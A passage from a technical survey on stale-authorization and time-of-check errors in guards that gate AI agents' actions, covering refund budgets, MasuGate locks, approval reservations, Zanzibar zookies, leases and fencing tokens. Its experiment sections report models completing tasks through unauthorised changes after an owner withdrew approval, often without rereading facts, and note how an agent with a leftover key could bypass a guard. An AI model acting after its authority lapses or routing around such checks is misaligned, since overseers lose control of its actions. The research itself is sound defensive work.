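| Recheck every condition | 0% | 0% | 39.9 µs |
| ATR | 0% | 0% | 10.8 µs |

The repetitions measure speed and confirm that the program behaves the same way each time, but they add no new situations. The developers wrote both the conditions and the correct answers, and no language model took part. ATR's perfect score therefore shows that it applies its rules correctly, but not that people or models would write correct rules.

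Rechecking every condition was just as safe, so ATR's advantage here is speed. With 4,093 recorded reads, ATR took 9.3 microseconds and the full recheck took about 2.6 milliseconds. Neither delay matters much to an agent that plans for several seconds. These times exclude network calls, and ATR's final check has to fetch all the required facts anyway. A guard that watches many pending actions should benefit more, because the index quickly finds the few actions that a change affects.

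Lyu and colleagues also tested what happens when the record is incomplete. They randomly removed the only link between a critical fact and the pending action, then made a harmful change to that fact. They ran 35,000 trials at each of three removal rates.

| Links removed | Harmful changes let through |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.95% |
| 5% | 5.05% |
| 10% | 9.97% |

Nearly every missing link led to an unsafe decision, because no other part of ATR covered the gap. A developer who isn't sure which readings mattered can link a decision to everything the model received. This causes more rechecks, and ATR still can't supply a condition that nobody wrote. If an input changes and there is no precise condition to test, ATR replans or blocks.

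### Two transfers from one budget

Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, start from the facts that several actions use. In their main example, a team may spend up to 10 credits a day and has already spent 9. Two agents each try to transfer 1 credit, one from Alice's account and the other from Bob's.

| Step | Alice's transfer | Bob's transfer | Team's spending |
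|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Check: 9 + 1 ≤ 10, so allowed | | 9 |
| 2 | | Check: 9 + 1 ≤ 10, so allowed | 9 |
| 3 | Commits | | 10 |
| 4 | | Commits | 11 |

Both checks were correct when they ran, but the team has now spent 11 credits. A version check on the accounts would not catch this, because the transfers take money from different accounts. They conflict only through the budget, which the policy reads and both transfers change. Peng and Wu call this form of TOCTOU error stale authorization.

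In MasuGate, the owner of the budget data declares which shared state each readable fact and each action involves. Every piece of shared state has a name, called a scope, such as `team-budget:research`. The owner declares that reading the team's spending uses this scope and that a transfer changes it. Someone else can then write the policy, which in this case denies a transfer if

$$\text{spent}(\text{team}) + \text{amount} > \text{limit}(\text{team}).$$

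The policy language has no loops and cannot call arbitrary code, so MasuGate can work out which declared facts a policy might read. It then locks the scopes the action needs, evaluates the policy, commits the effect and releases the locks. If Alice's transfer gets the lock first, Bob's waits, and MasuGate then finds 10 credits spent and denies it. Another team's transfer has a different scope, so it can run at the same time.

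The locked scopes must include everything the policy reads, R^P, and everything the effect reads or writes, R^E and W^E:

$$R^P \cup R^E \cup W^E \subseteq \text{locked scopes}.$$

Locking too many scopes is safe but makes more actions wait.

### Policy-state serializability

Peng and Wu call the property that MasuGate should guarantee policy-state serializability. It holds if one can arrange all the completed requests in a single order in which every decision is correct for the state immediately before it. Let S_i be the state before request i, P_i the policy and E_i the effect of the request. In slightly simplified notation, the decision d_i and the next state are

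$$d_i = P_i(\text{request}_i, S_i), \qquad S_{i+1} = \begin{cases} E_i(S_i) & \text{if } d_i = \text{allow} \\ S_i & \text{if } d_i = \text{deny.} \end{cases}$$

As in strict serializability, the order must match real time and produce the effects and final state that actually occurred. In the budget example, whichever transfer comes first raises the spending to 10, and the policy must then deny the other. No order allows both, so a total of 11 violates the property.

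Unlike strict serializability, the definition covers only the facts that policies read, so the rest of the database can follow weaker rules. MasuGate satisfies the definition if the owners' declarations are complete and every change to the shared facts goes through MasuGate. The guarantee fails if, for example, an administrator's script edits the budget directly.

### Races for the same budget

Peng and Wu tested a PostgreSQL version of MasuGate with 256 transfers competing for a budget that had room for 50. They ran the test with five random seeds.

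| Method | Transfers committed, average | Stale authorizations, worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Check, then act | 79.4 | 30 |
| Cedar, with the budget figure supplied by the caller | 80.8 | 31 |
| One lock for the whole system | 50 | 0 |
| Transaction written by hand for this policy | 50 | 0 |
| MasuGate | 50 | 0 |

The calling program gave Cedar a budget figure that could change before the transfer committed, so the result doesn't mean Cedar misapplied the rule. A single lock and a handwritten transaction were as safe as MasuGate, so the case for MasuGate depends on speed and maintenance.

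To measure speed, Peng and Wu had 32 clients make transfers from 16 budgets. When transfers involved no extra work, MasuGate handled 88.9 a second, about 13% fewer than the single lock. When each transfer took another 10 milliseconds while holding its locks, MasuGate handled 86.4 a second and the single lock handled 52.7. Using separate locks is therefore slower than using a single lock when actions are very short, but faster once they take longer.

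The handwritten transaction ran at about the same speed as MasuGate, but its policy is part of the database code. Five trial changes to the policy would have required editing 22 lines of that code. With MasuGate, the changes required editing 18 lines of policy and four of trusted code, which makes a new rule less likely to break the payment.

A scripted purchasing test shows that protecting one limit isn't enough. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit has a built-in guard for each agent's daily costs, and no run exceeded that limit. However, the toolkit's decisions about team budgets and stock were separate from the database writes. It committed an average of 71.6 purchases, of which 12.6 were no longer justified. MasuGate committed an average of 70.6, all of them valid.

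### Reserving money during an approval

A lock works well when it is held for a few milliseconds, but the refund has to wait 25 minutes for a manager's approval. Rechecking the allowance after the approval prevents an unsafe write, but if another agent has spent the money by then, the guard has to refuse a refund that the manager has just approved. Peng and Wu call this a stale approval.

The system can avoid this by reserving 80 of the 100 GBP when the agent asks for approval, so other agents can use only the remaining 20. If the manager approves, the refund uses the reserved money. Otherwise, the 80 GBP becomes available again. The system must create each reservation atomically, or two refunds could reserve the same money. Patrick O'Neil described this technique for databases in 1986 as the escrow method.

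In Peng and Wu's test, one transfer waited a second for approval. Meanwhile, another transfer tried to use the same budget, and 16 unrelated transfers ran.

| Method | Unrelated transfers completed during the wait | Competing transfer | Transfer awaiting approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold one lock for the whole system | 0 of 16 | Waits | Commits |
| MasuGate: recheck after approval | 16 of 16 | Commits | Loses its budget |
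| MasuGate: keep this budget locked | 16 of 16 | Waits about a second, then fails | Commits |
| MasuGate: reserve the amount | 16 of 16 | Fails at once | Commits |

A larger test used 64 clients and up to 64 budgets, with one transfer in ten needing approval. The test included competitors for the same budgets, which made lost approvals likely. Rechecking lost every pending approval, while reservations and held locks lost none. But the prototype was slow under this load. With 64 budgets and reservations, only 12.4% of unrelated transfers finished within the one-second wait. The figure with rechecking was only 18.0%, so reservations were not the main cause of the delay.

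Reservations can cause needless blocks. If the guard blocks a 30 GBP refund because 80 GBP is reserved for a larger one, and the manager then rejects the larger refund, the smaller one would have been safe. A shop could make the smaller refund wait instead of blocking it, or put a time limit on reservations. Reservations also work only for things that a system can set aside, such as money, stock or the exclusive right to handle an order. The guard still has to recheck facts that can't be reserved, such as whether a product is defective.

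### Dependencies nobody declared

ATR and MasuGate both fail if the record of dependencies has a gap. MasuGate rejects a policy at startup if the policy reads a fact for which the data owner hasn't declared any scope. But if the owner declares only some of the scopes, MasuGate locks only those and can't detect the omission.

Khan (2026) tries to avoid manual declarations with *S-Bus*, a server between a group of agents and their shared records. Whenever an agent fetches a record over HTTP, the server logs the record's name and version. When the agent later writes something, the server compares every logged version with the current one and rejects the write if any other record has changed.

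In Khan's example, two agents read a database design that specifies PostgreSQL, and another agent then changes it to SQLite. S-Bus rejects the first two agents' work until they read the new design. In a test with four agents planning data pipelines, 590 of 639 writes relied on an outdated version of another record when the check was off, compared with none of 638 when it was on. Because S-Bus checks versions, it also rejects writes after harmless changes.

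The log misses information that agents reuse without fetching it again. Khan recorded 8,400 steps of coding work by GPT-4o-mini, now an old model, and found that 73.9% of reads were invisible at the HTTP layer. The share ranged from 51% to 84% across task types. A program counted a hidden read when the model's output named a record without a matching fetch. The count therefore includes records that were named but did not influence the work, and omits information the model used without naming its source.

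Khan says in one passage that a matching fetch must occur in the same step, and in another that it can occur at any time in the session. The difference matters because if the agent fetched the record in an earlier step, S-Bus still has its version and can detect a change. A later experiment suggests that agents had usually fetched the record earlier, because the log for the whole session contained 99.8% of the records they said they had used. The 73.9% therefore probably measures how often agents work from earlier readings, most of which are still in the log. In another experiment, where agents had to fetch every record at each step, the hidden share was only 7.4%.

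The 99.8% figure relies on the agents' own lists of the records they used, and those lists were unreliable. A language model judged that 32% of the uses the agents claimed were unfounded, and a human annotator put the share at 49%. The figure also omits any records that an agent used but didn't report.

For a refund guard, the log has to cover the whole task, including the wait for approval. If it covers only the latest step, or if its entries expire after ten minutes, it won't contain the allowance the agent read 25 minutes earlier.

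Another option is to have a language model identify the dependencies from the agent's output. When Khan compared this approach with the agents' own lists, three language models found between 59% and 77% of the listed records, while a keyword search found 7.3%. The true share missed may be smaller, because the lists were too long. Still, if a similar share of ATR's links were missing, its omission test suggests that many harmful changes would get through.

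Using both a log of the agent's reads and a written predicate leaves fewer gaps than using either alone. Even a complete log contains only what the agent read, so it omits the fraud flag if the agent never looked it up, but a predicate can still require the flag. The log can also reveal a dependency that the developer forgot to include in the predicate.

### Unchanged inputs or a still-valid action

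*When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) extends this kind of logging to documents, policies and approvals. In its design, a trusted program records every input and passes it to the agent. The paper then proposes two criteria for allowing the action.

Cognitive serializability, the stricter of the two criteria, requires every recorded input, including the policy, to still match what the agent saw and to stay unchanged until the effect commits. The weaker criterion, effect-compatible cognitive admission, allows inputs to have changed, but a rule must approve the action using the current values, which must also stay fixed until the commit. The two criteria resemble a version guard and a predicate guard, respectively, but cover more than database records.

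The weaker criterion works well if a rule can express everything that matters, but the strict one is safer when the agent's judgment is hard to turn into a rule. Suppose the agent decides from a photograph that a product is defective, and the customer then replaces the photograph. A rule that checks only the amount and the delivery status would allow the refund, while the strict criterion would reject it.

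A rule under the weaker criterion has to test all the current values together. Suppose a company wants to order 60 units when it has already committed to 20 and the limit is 100. The order still fits if the commitments rise to 35, since 60 + 35 = 95. It also fits if the limit falls to 80 while the commitments stay at 20. If both changes happen, the total of 95 exceeds the limit of 80, but a guard that checked each change separately would still allow the order.

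In a simulated purchasing system where inputs changed for 20% of actions, the strict criterion let 80.1% of all actions commit and the weaker one 92.8%. He and Yu report that no invalid action got through, but one of their test cases contradicts this. It involves an order of 60 units, existing commitments of 45 and a limit of 80. In their formal discussion, they correctly call this order invalid because the total is 105. In their evaluation, they treat it as valid and report that the weaker criterion allowed it every time. Unless the description contains an error, the weaker criterion allowed an order that took the total above the limit, so the 92.8% may include other invalid actions.

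He and Yu also identify an easily overlooked dependency on whether a document is still valid. A supplier's certificate can be identical to the copy the agent read even though the issuer has since withdrawn it, so the guard has to record the certificate's current validity as well as its contents. The same applies to a refund policy that the shop has replaced without editing the old document. If a dependency is missing from the record, neither criterion offers any guarantee, and He and Yu warn that the guard may not fail closed.

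### Telling the agent what has changed

If a guard finds that a fact has changed, it can refuse the action, but the agent may then have to redo minutes of work. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that notifies the agent of the change and lets it decide what to correct.

In one test on a Kubernetes cluster, agent A repaired services that were running the wrong software image, while agent B prepared a trial copy of one service. B had read the image's name before A corrected it, so the trial copy used the wrong image. CoAgent notified B of the correction, and B updated only the image name. B's fix took 6.4 seconds, compared with about 29 seconds when B had to start again.

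Unrestricted notices could keep agents correcting each other forever. Suppose one agent sets x to half of y, and another sets y to half of x. Each update makes the other agent's result outdated. CoAgent prevents this by ranking the agents at the start and sending notices only from earlier-ranked agents to later-ranked ones. The result should match what the agents would have produced by working one after another in that order.

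The researchers tested ten pairs of conflicting tasks ten times each, using an inexpensive DeepSeek model.

| Method | Speed compared with one agent at a time | Token cost compared with one agent at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Locks held until an agent finishes | 1.04 times | – |
| Start again after a conflict | 0.93 times | 1.83 times |
| CoAgent | 1.4 times | 1.15 times |

Without any coordination, only 13% of runs ended correctly. CoAgent's rate of correct runs came within about five percentage points of the rate when the agents ran one at a time. In five of the 100 runs, an agent received a notice but misjudged whether the change mattered.

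CoAgent also depends on each tool declaring what it reads and changes. If a declaration is incomplete, the affected agent may never receive a notice. A guard that issues refunds therefore shouldn't rely on notices alone. Notices can help the agent revise its plan while it waits for approval, and a predicate check at the commit catches changes the agent misjudged, as long as the predicate covers them.

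Most tools in CoAgent can undo their changes, so the system can correct writes made out of sequence. Payments and emails can't be undone, so CoAgent holds them until every earlier-ranked agent has finished. If one of those agents is waiting 25 minutes for a manager, a later-ranked agent's refund has to wait too, even if it concerns a different order.

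## Permissions and resources held in different systems

In the refund example, the guard checks the policy service at 10:25:03 and finds that the agent has authority to issue refunds. Suppose a manager withdraws that authority half a second later. The payment processor still commits the refund at 10:25:04, because its own records have not changed. The order has the same version and shows no earlier refund, so both a version check and a predicate check on the order pass. The refund is still an unsafe write, because the agent no longer had authority to make it.

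A shared lock would prevent this within one database, but no single transaction covers the policy service and the payment processor. A coordinator can make two databases commit together, but both must support the same protocol and hold their locks while they wait for each other. A shop can't normally require that of an outside payment company. In the ShiftGuard tests, the policy check outside the write failed because no single transaction covered both.

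### Old permissions on new content

Access-control systems had this problem long before AI agents. Google keeps the permissions for Calendar, Drive, YouTube and hundreds of other services in one system, Zanzibar, separate from the documents and videos themselves. Pang, Cáceres and colleagues (2019) describe the "new enemy" problem in *Zanzibar*. Alice removes Bob from the list of people who may read a document, then asks Charlie to add new text to it. If the system checks Bob against a copy of the list from before his removal, he can read the new text even though it was added after he lost access.

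Applying two permission changes out of order can cause the same problem. Suppose Alice removes Bob from a folder, and Charlie then moves new documents into the folder, where they inherit its permissions. If a check applies the second change without the first, Bob can read the new documents.

Always using the newest list would prevent both errors, but Zanzibar answers millions of checks a second from copies in more than 30 locations, and confirming that a copy is current can require a round trip between regions. Zanzibar instead uses a consistency token called a zookie, which contains a timestamp:

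1. When Charlie is about to save his text, the document service asks Zanzibar whether he may edit the document. Zanzibar checks the latest permissions and returns a zookie with the time of that check.
2. The document service stores the zookie and the new text in one atomic write.
3. When Bob tries to open the document, the service sends the zookie with its request. Zanzibar must then use permissions at least as recent as the zookie.

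If Alice removed Bob at time 100 and the zookie's timestamp is 105, every check on the new text reflects the removal. The underlying database, Spanner, makes this work worldwide by giving a later timestamp to any change that follows from an earlier one.

Most checks concern older content, so the method is fast. Requests with zookies more than ten seconds old were about a hundred times as common as those with newer ones, and the system could usually answer them from a nearby copy of the data. Even at the busiest times, half of these checks took no more than about 3 milliseconds, and 99% took no more than about 20.

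A zookie limits how old the permissions used in a check can be, but it doesn't stop them from changing afterwards. Zanzibar doesn't require the check on Charlie's edit to be in the same transaction as the edit, so if Alice removes Charlie after the check but before the edit, the edit still goes through. Stronger reads don't prevent this either. SpiceDB, AuthZed's system based on Zanzibar's design, has a "fully consistent" mode that skips the cache and is much slower. It takes its snapshot at the start of the call, so the check doesn't include anything written later.

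### When an old permission is good enough

Some use of old permissions is unavoidable. *Stale-Safe Security Properties for Group-Based Secure Information Sharing* (Krishnan, Niu and colleagues, 2008) is an attempt to define when it is acceptable. In the paper's setting, members of a group read encrypted files on their own computers, sometimes offline. Each computer keeps a copy of the member's permissions and occasionally refreshes it from a central server.

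Suppose the administrator removes a member just after a refresh. The member then opens two files, one that was in the group before the refresh and one added after it. Opening the older file reveals little, because the member could have read it legitimately at the time of the refresh. Opening the newer file reveals content the member never had permission to read. The same copy of the permissions is therefore recent enough for the older file but too old for the newer one. Zanzibar's zookies distinguish between old and new text in a similar way.

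Krishnan and colleagues write their properties in temporal logic. All the properties require that every refresh since the request has confirmed the permission, but they differ in how recent the last confirmation must be. In the refund example, suppose the agent requests the refund at 10:00:15 and the payment commits at 10:25:04.

| Property | Last confirmation of the permission | Readings of the agent's authority that qualify |
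|---|---|---|
| Weak stale safety | May come before the request | The agent's own reading from 10:00:10 |
| Strong stale safety | Must come between the request and the action | Any reading after 10:00:15 |
| Timely strong stale safety, with a ten-second limit | Must also come within ten seconds of the action | Any reading from 10:24:54 onwards |

The timely versions can also limit the age of the request. With a ten-minute limit, the guard would reject this refund because the approval took 25 minutes.

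Krishnan and colleagues consider the weak property suitable for many reads but risky for writes. A former member could put harmful code into the group's files, and others might run it before anyone removed it. For actions that wait for approval, even the strong property is too loose, because a reading from 10:01 satisfies it despite being 24 minutes old at the commit. A refund guard needs the timely version. Even that version allows a payment if the manager withdraws the agent's authority after the last confirmation.

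### How long a revocation takes to spread

A permission read one second before the payment can still be minutes out of date, because large permission systems are replicated. According to Google Cloud's *Access change propagation*, last updated in August 2026, an access policy change typically takes two minutes to reach the whole system and may take seven minutes or longer. *Troubleshoot IAM* also describes AWS's permission service as eventually consistent and tells developers to design for the delays.

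Login tokens add another delay, because a service may accept a token without checking with the issuer again. Microsoft (2025) explains that tokens for its development platform Azure DevOps traditionally worked for up to an hour, even after somebody had disabled the account. Its newer method, continuous access evaluation, notifies the service of such events. Microsoft aims for a nearly immediate response but warns that it can take up to 15 minutes.

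| Change | Documented delay |
|---|---|
| Google Cloud: edit to an access policy | Typically 2 minutes, potentially 7 or longer |
| Google Cloud: change to a group's members | Typically several minutes, potentially hours or longer |
| Azure DevOps: disabled account, ordinary token | Up to an hour |
| Microsoft: continuous access evaluation | Near real time, but up to 15 minutes |

In Google Cloud, removing someone from a group generally needs longer to take effect than adding someone. A delayed removal is also more dangerous, because a refund agent that has lost its authority can keep paying out money, while a delayed addition may cause a new agent a few needless blocks.

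Measured delays can also be much longer than users expect. In *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, Leon of the security company Aikido deleted a key in each of ten trials, then sent three to five requests a second with it until none had succeeded for several minutes. The last successful request came between about 8 and 23 minutes after the deletion, with a median of around 16. Google had stated in its deletion dialog that the key could no longer make requests. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another, so one refused request doesn't prove that a key has stopped working. Another type of Google credential, the service account key, stopped working after about five seconds, so long delays aren't inevitable at Google's scale.

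### The five parts of a justification

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes a rule called commit-time authorization, which requires at least one complete and current justification to cover the exact effect when it commits. A justification has five parts, which often come from different systems.

| Part | What must hold at the commit | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
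| Grant | An approval for this exact effect is live | The manager has approved an 80 GBP refund for order 12345 and has not withdrawn the approval |
| Premises | The facts behind the approval are current | The order is at the version the manager saw |
| Dependencies | Earlier steps are complete | The fraud check has finished |
| Binding | The call matches the approved effect | The call has the same order number, amount and operation |
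| Eligibility | The task or route is still allowed | Nobody has cancelled the agent's task |

Every policy must require a grant and a binding, and its author decides which of the other parts apply. Let σ be the authoritative state, c the exact effect and J a justification with grant g, premises P, dependencies O, binding b and eligibility e. In slightly simplified notation, J is valid if

$$\begin{aligned}\text{Valid}(\sigma,c,J)={}&\text{Shape}(J)\wedge\text{Trusted}(J)\wedge\text{Coherent}(J)\\&\wedge\text{Live}_\sigma(g,c)\wedge\text{Current}_\sigma(P)\wedge\text{Ready}_\sigma(O)\\&\wedge\text{Bound}(b,c)\wedge\text{Eligible}_\sigma(e).\end{aligned}$$

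The last five conditions correspond to the rows of the table. "Shape" means every required part is present exactly once. "Trusted" means each part comes from a system entitled to supply it, so the agent can't vouch for its own approval. "Coherent" means all parts name the same justification.

The effect may commit if some justification J in the set of candidates 𝒞 is valid:

$$\exists J\in\mathcal C:\ \text{Valid}(\sigma,c,J).$$

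If two managers have approved the refund and one withdraws, the other's approval is enough, provided that it is complete and current by itself.

### A live approval for the wrong version

The requirement that all parts belong to one justification prevents an error that is easy to miss. For example, an agent needs approval to change a support ticket. The owner gives approval 3 while the ticket is at version 7. Someone then edits the ticket, creating version 8. The owner gives approval 4 for version 8 and later revokes approval 4, but approval 3 stays live.

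| | Approval 3 | Approval 4 | Mixture of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Live | Revoked | Live, from approval 3 |
| Ticket version in the premise | 7, out of date | 8, current | 8, current, from approval 4 |
| Valid justification | No | No | No |

A guard that tests each part separately correctly finds a live approval and a current version, so it allows the change. But nobody who has seen version 8 still approves of changing it, and the edit that produced version 8 may be why the owner revoked approval 4. The rule requires a single justification in which every part is good, while the separate tests show only that each part is good in some justification.

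To enforce this, each system signs its fact together with the identifier of the justification it belongs to. The mixture contains two identifiers, so it fails the coherence test. Santos-Grueiro proved in Lean that every accepted justification contains a live approval for the current version if the issuing systems are honest, identifiers are unique and the policy requires a premise. So far the mixture has occurred only in constructed tests, so its frequency in real products is unknown.

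### Seventeen published flaws

Simpler failures have occurred in products that people use. Santos-Grueiro searched security advisories for cases where an agent's lasting action went beyond what somebody had approved, and found 17 in the coding tools Cursor and Claude Code and the agent program OpenClaw. The developers have fixed all of them.

In 12 cases, the product ran something the approval didn't cover, even though nothing had changed between the approval and the action. In one case, an OpenClaw user could choose to always allow an exact command, and the program would then also accept the same command with different arguments. In another case, the approval window left out some arguments. Claude Code could install a plugin from a branch whose name matched the exact version the user had approved.

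In the other five, the approval remained in effect after something relevant had changed. For example, somebody rewrote a script after a user had approved it, and OpenClaw ran the new version. Another OpenClaw flaw let a queued action run after the owner had tightened the policy.

A faster guard or fresher readings would not have helped with the first 12 advisories, because no fact had gone stale. These cases need a stricter match between the approval and the call. In the refund example, an approval that records only "refund for order 12345" would also cover a refund of 800 GBP. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so the 12-to-5 split is weak evidence about agent products in general.

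### What models do when an approval changes

Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents notice that they are no longer authorized to act. Five models worked on 18 tasks that ended in a lasting change to a local service. The prompt allowed the change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. After the agent's first preparation or write, the owner withdrew the approval or changed another part of the justification. The agent either received no signal, received a factual notice with the next result, or had a tool for looking up the current status.

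The table shows how many runs completed the task through an unauthorised change when no guard checked the approval.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool available | Runs that used the tool after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 6 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 34 of 36 |
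| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 12 of 36 |

Fable has fewer runs because its provider's filter for cybersecurity requests refused the rest.

The figures without a signal make the models' judgement look worse than it was. The agent had no way to find out about most of the 36 changes, including every withdrawn approval, so any task it completed after one of them counted as unauthorised. Its ordinary reading tools would have revealed the other 14, but the models still went ahead in 8 to 13 of those cases (6 of 11 for Fable) without rereading the facts they had read earlier.

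A notice helped the three strongest models a great deal. It helped Qwen less, mainly because Qwen often sent the write at the same time as the preparation, before any notice could arrive. The status tool helped GPT, the only model that used it consistently. An optional lookup is therefore a weak safeguard, and even an agent that always checks can lose its authority after its last check.

### LangChain and OpenHands

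In LangChain, a common framework for building agents, that last check can come long before the action. Its approval feature pauses the agent, waits for a person to accept the call, and then runs it without rereading the approval or any outside state. Santos-Grueiro had the same five models change tickets through this feature while an owner altered the relevant facts during the pause. All 28 writes that had reached an approval went through without authority. None did when a guard checked the justification before the tool ran and again inside the ticket service's transaction. A better model would not have prevented the unauthorized writes, because the model has no turn between the owner's change and the write.

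The guard also blocked some harmless work. The test policy tied each approval to the version of the whole ticket, so an edit to a field the agent had never read caused three or four refusals per model. The version guards in the ShiftGuard tests had the same weakness, which a narrower premise would avoid.

All five models also created a conflict between their own writes by sending two in one message, both with approvals for version 7. The first write raised the version, so the second write's approval was no longer current. LangChain on its own applied both writes, while the guard refused the second. GPT and Gemma then read the ticket again and got a new approval.

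In another test, agents running on OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, were asked to fix a bug, run the tests and publish the result to a production system. In some runs, the owner silently revoked the permission to publish after the agent had read it. When the release service checked only that the code repository was unchanged, GPT, Fable and Sonnet published in all 12 runs with a revocation. When it also checked the permission in the same atomic step, they published to production in none of the 12. In 11 of those protected runs, they published instead to a staging system, a separate copy for trials, which they had separate permission to use. The instructions had named this alternative, so the result doesn't show that agents would find one unaided. Qwen and Gemma rarely got as far as publishing, whether or not the permission was revoked.

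Every unauthorised version had passed its tests, and ordinary scoring would have counted it as a success. The original τ-bench scorer compares only the final database, so across three tasks it also gave full marks to 13 runs in which the agent had changed an account after losing permission.

### Leases

A system can enforce a permission from another system only if it receives the permission in a form it can rely on. One such form is a lease, which Gray and Cheriton (1989) invented in *Leases* for client computers that keep copies of files from a central server. A lease gives its holder a right for a limited time. While a client has a lease on a file, the server may not change the file without the client's consent. If the server can't reach the client, it waits until the lease runs out.

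For the refund, the policy service could give the guard a ten-second lease on the agent's authorisation. A manager who wants to withdraw the authorisation during the lease must wait until the guard gives it up or the ten seconds pass. The guard's reading can't go stale while the lease lasts, so the refund is safe if it commits in that time. An ordinary access token doesn't give this protection, because its issuer can disable the account immediately while the token still works.

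Leases can delay revocations when something fails. If the guard crashes or loses its connection, the revocation has to wait until the lease expires. If the policy service crashes, it must still honour the leases it had already granted. The simplest way to do this is to refuse all changes after a restart for the length of the longest lease. A one-hour lease could therefore block revocations for an hour.

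Clocks matter as well. A lease fails if the server's clock runs fast or the holder's runs slow, since the holder may then act on a lease that the server considers finished. Gray and Cheriton subtract the time the lease takes to arrive, d, and an allowance for clock error, ε, from the server's term:

$$t_{\text{holder}}=\max(0,\ t_{\text{server}}-d-\varepsilon).$$

With a ten-second lease term, 0.05 seconds of delay and an allowance of 0.1 seconds, the guard can rely on the lease for 9.85 seconds. Short terms lose little efficiency. In one file system, ten-second leases cut the messages needed to keep copies consistent by 90% compared with using no leases.

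### Single-use reservations

Santos-Grueiro uses a different kind of reservation when one service holds the approval and another holds the ticket. The approval service checks the justification and issues a reservation for the right to make one exact change, whereas MasuGate's reservations set aside part of a budget. The reservation names the approval, the effect, the policy version and the ticket's version, and it has an expiry time and a single-use identifier. The ticket service checks all of this and uses up the reservation in the same transaction as the write.

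In a test of 300 runs, the method prevented errors that simpler checks allowed.

| Method | Owner revokes the approval before the recheck | Owner revokes it after the recheck |
|---|---|---|
| Check the ticket's version during the write | Unauthorised write | Unauthorised write |
| Reread both services, then write | Blocked | Unauthorised write |
| Check the approval, get a reservation, then write | Blocked | Blocked |

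The result in the lower right corner covers only runs in which the owner revoked the approval before the approval service issued the reservation, so the service could still refuse. Once issued, a reservation stays valid even if the approval is revoked. If the policy service issues a one-second reservation at 10:25:03.2 and the manager withdraws the authority at 10:25:03.5, the payment processor can still accept the refund at 10:25:04.

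The method thus limits the error without removing it. If the reservation lasts τ seconds and each service's clock is within ε of the true time, the write can happen at most

$$\tau+2\varepsilon$$

after the reservation was issued. The factor of two covers the worst case, in which the issuer's clock is ahead by ε and the other service's clock is behind by ε. This is a promise much like timely stale safety. Stopping a refund at once would require a way to cancel reservations, or a joint commit by both services.

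Shorter reservations narrow that window but are more likely to expire before they are used. In one test, 16 workers shared a single client program, and the median time between getting a reservation and using it was 342 milliseconds, so almost all reservations with a 100-millisecond limit expired before use. When each worker had its own program, the delay fell to about 21 milliseconds, and more than 95% of writes succeeded if the workers were changing different tickets. When all 16 tried to change the same ticket, only one could succeed, however long the reservations lasted, because the first write raised the ticket's version number and the other 15 workers had specified the old one.

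If the approval service is down, the guard can't get a reservation and the refund has to wait. If the payment processor is down or slow, the reservation expires unused and the guard needs another. Santos-Grueiro did not test longer outages.

In normal operation, the method took about 47 to 57 milliseconds from the first check to the committed write. Choosing a complete justification added 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the first check and less than a millisecond on average to the whole process, compared with a simpler program that used the same evidence and reservations.

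### Fencing tokens

A lease or a lock with a time limit doesn't protect a resource from a write that arrives after it expires. Kleppmann (2016) describes a client that acquires a lock on a file, then pauses for garbage collection. The lock expires, another client acquires it and writes to the file, and the first client resumes and overwrites that work. Checking the expiry time just before the write doesn't help, because the pause can fall between the check and the write. Network delays can cause the same problem. In one incident at GitHub, messages arrived about 90 seconds late.

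Kleppmann's remedy is a fencing token, a number that increases each time an agent acquires the lock. Suppose agent A acquires the lock on an order and gets token 33, then pauses until the lock expires. Agent B gets token 34 and issues the refund. When A resumes and sends its own refund with token 33, the payment processor rejects that refund because it has already handled token 34. The same rule should have stopped the slow Enactor in the DynamoDB outage from replacing a new plan with an old one.

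The system that commits the effect must remember the highest token it has seen and reject lower ones. The etcd project, whose database can hand out such locks, likewise notes that a lease alone can't keep an outdated client from writing. The lock service must also never repeat a token or issue a lower one, even after a crash, which usually requires several servers that agree on each step. While too few of them are running, nobody can acquire a new lock.

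Fencing tokens work well for stopping an old lock holder from overwriting a newer one's work, but they are poorly suited to revoking permissions. If the manager withdraws agent A's authority and nobody else acquires the lock, the highest number the payment processor has received is still 33 or lower, and A's late refund goes through. To prevent that, the policy service would have to send the processor a higher number when it revokes the permission, and the revocation would take effect only once that message arrived.

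### Gaps in the declared policy

Like ATR and MasuGate, all these methods protect only declared facts. A justification can be complete, current and coherent even if the policy leaves out the account's fraud flag. Declaring too many facts causes needless blocks, as in the LangChain test.

They also depend on the systems that supply the facts. If the approval service, through fraud or a bug, labels approval 3 as belonging to version 8, the mixture from the ticket example becomes a valid justification. In one test, Santos-Grueiro made the lookup program report outdated facts as current, and the first check passed in all three test systems. One of the two cross-service prototypes took the ticket's version from what the agent had observed instead of from the approval's own record. The proof about live approvals for the current version does not cover that design.

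Finally, as with LeanGuard, the check can only stop actions that pass through it. An agent with its own key to the payment processor, perhaps left over from an earlier version of the software, can bypass the check unless the processor itself requires a justification or reservation. Deleting the key prevents this, but if the processor's deletions take effect as slowly as Google's did in Leon's tests, the agent could keep issuing refunds for another quarter of an hour.

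## Finding out whether an action has already happened

One condition in the refund example is that nobody has refunded the order yet. The agent's own action can make this condition false without the agent or the guard having a record of it. The payment processor may issue the refund just before the connection fails, or after the guard has stopped waiting for a reply. The agent may also crash after the payment and resume from a state saved before it sent the request. The guard then has to determine whether a second request would complete the task or pay the customer twice.

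### Three histories behind one timeout

Suppose the refund request goes out at 10:25:04 and no reply arrives within ten seconds, so the tool reports a timeout. The guard then queries a copy of the processor's records, which shows no refund. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) describes three sequences of events that fit these observations.

| Time | What the caller observes | Request lost | Request delayed | Reply lost |
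|---|---|---|---|---|
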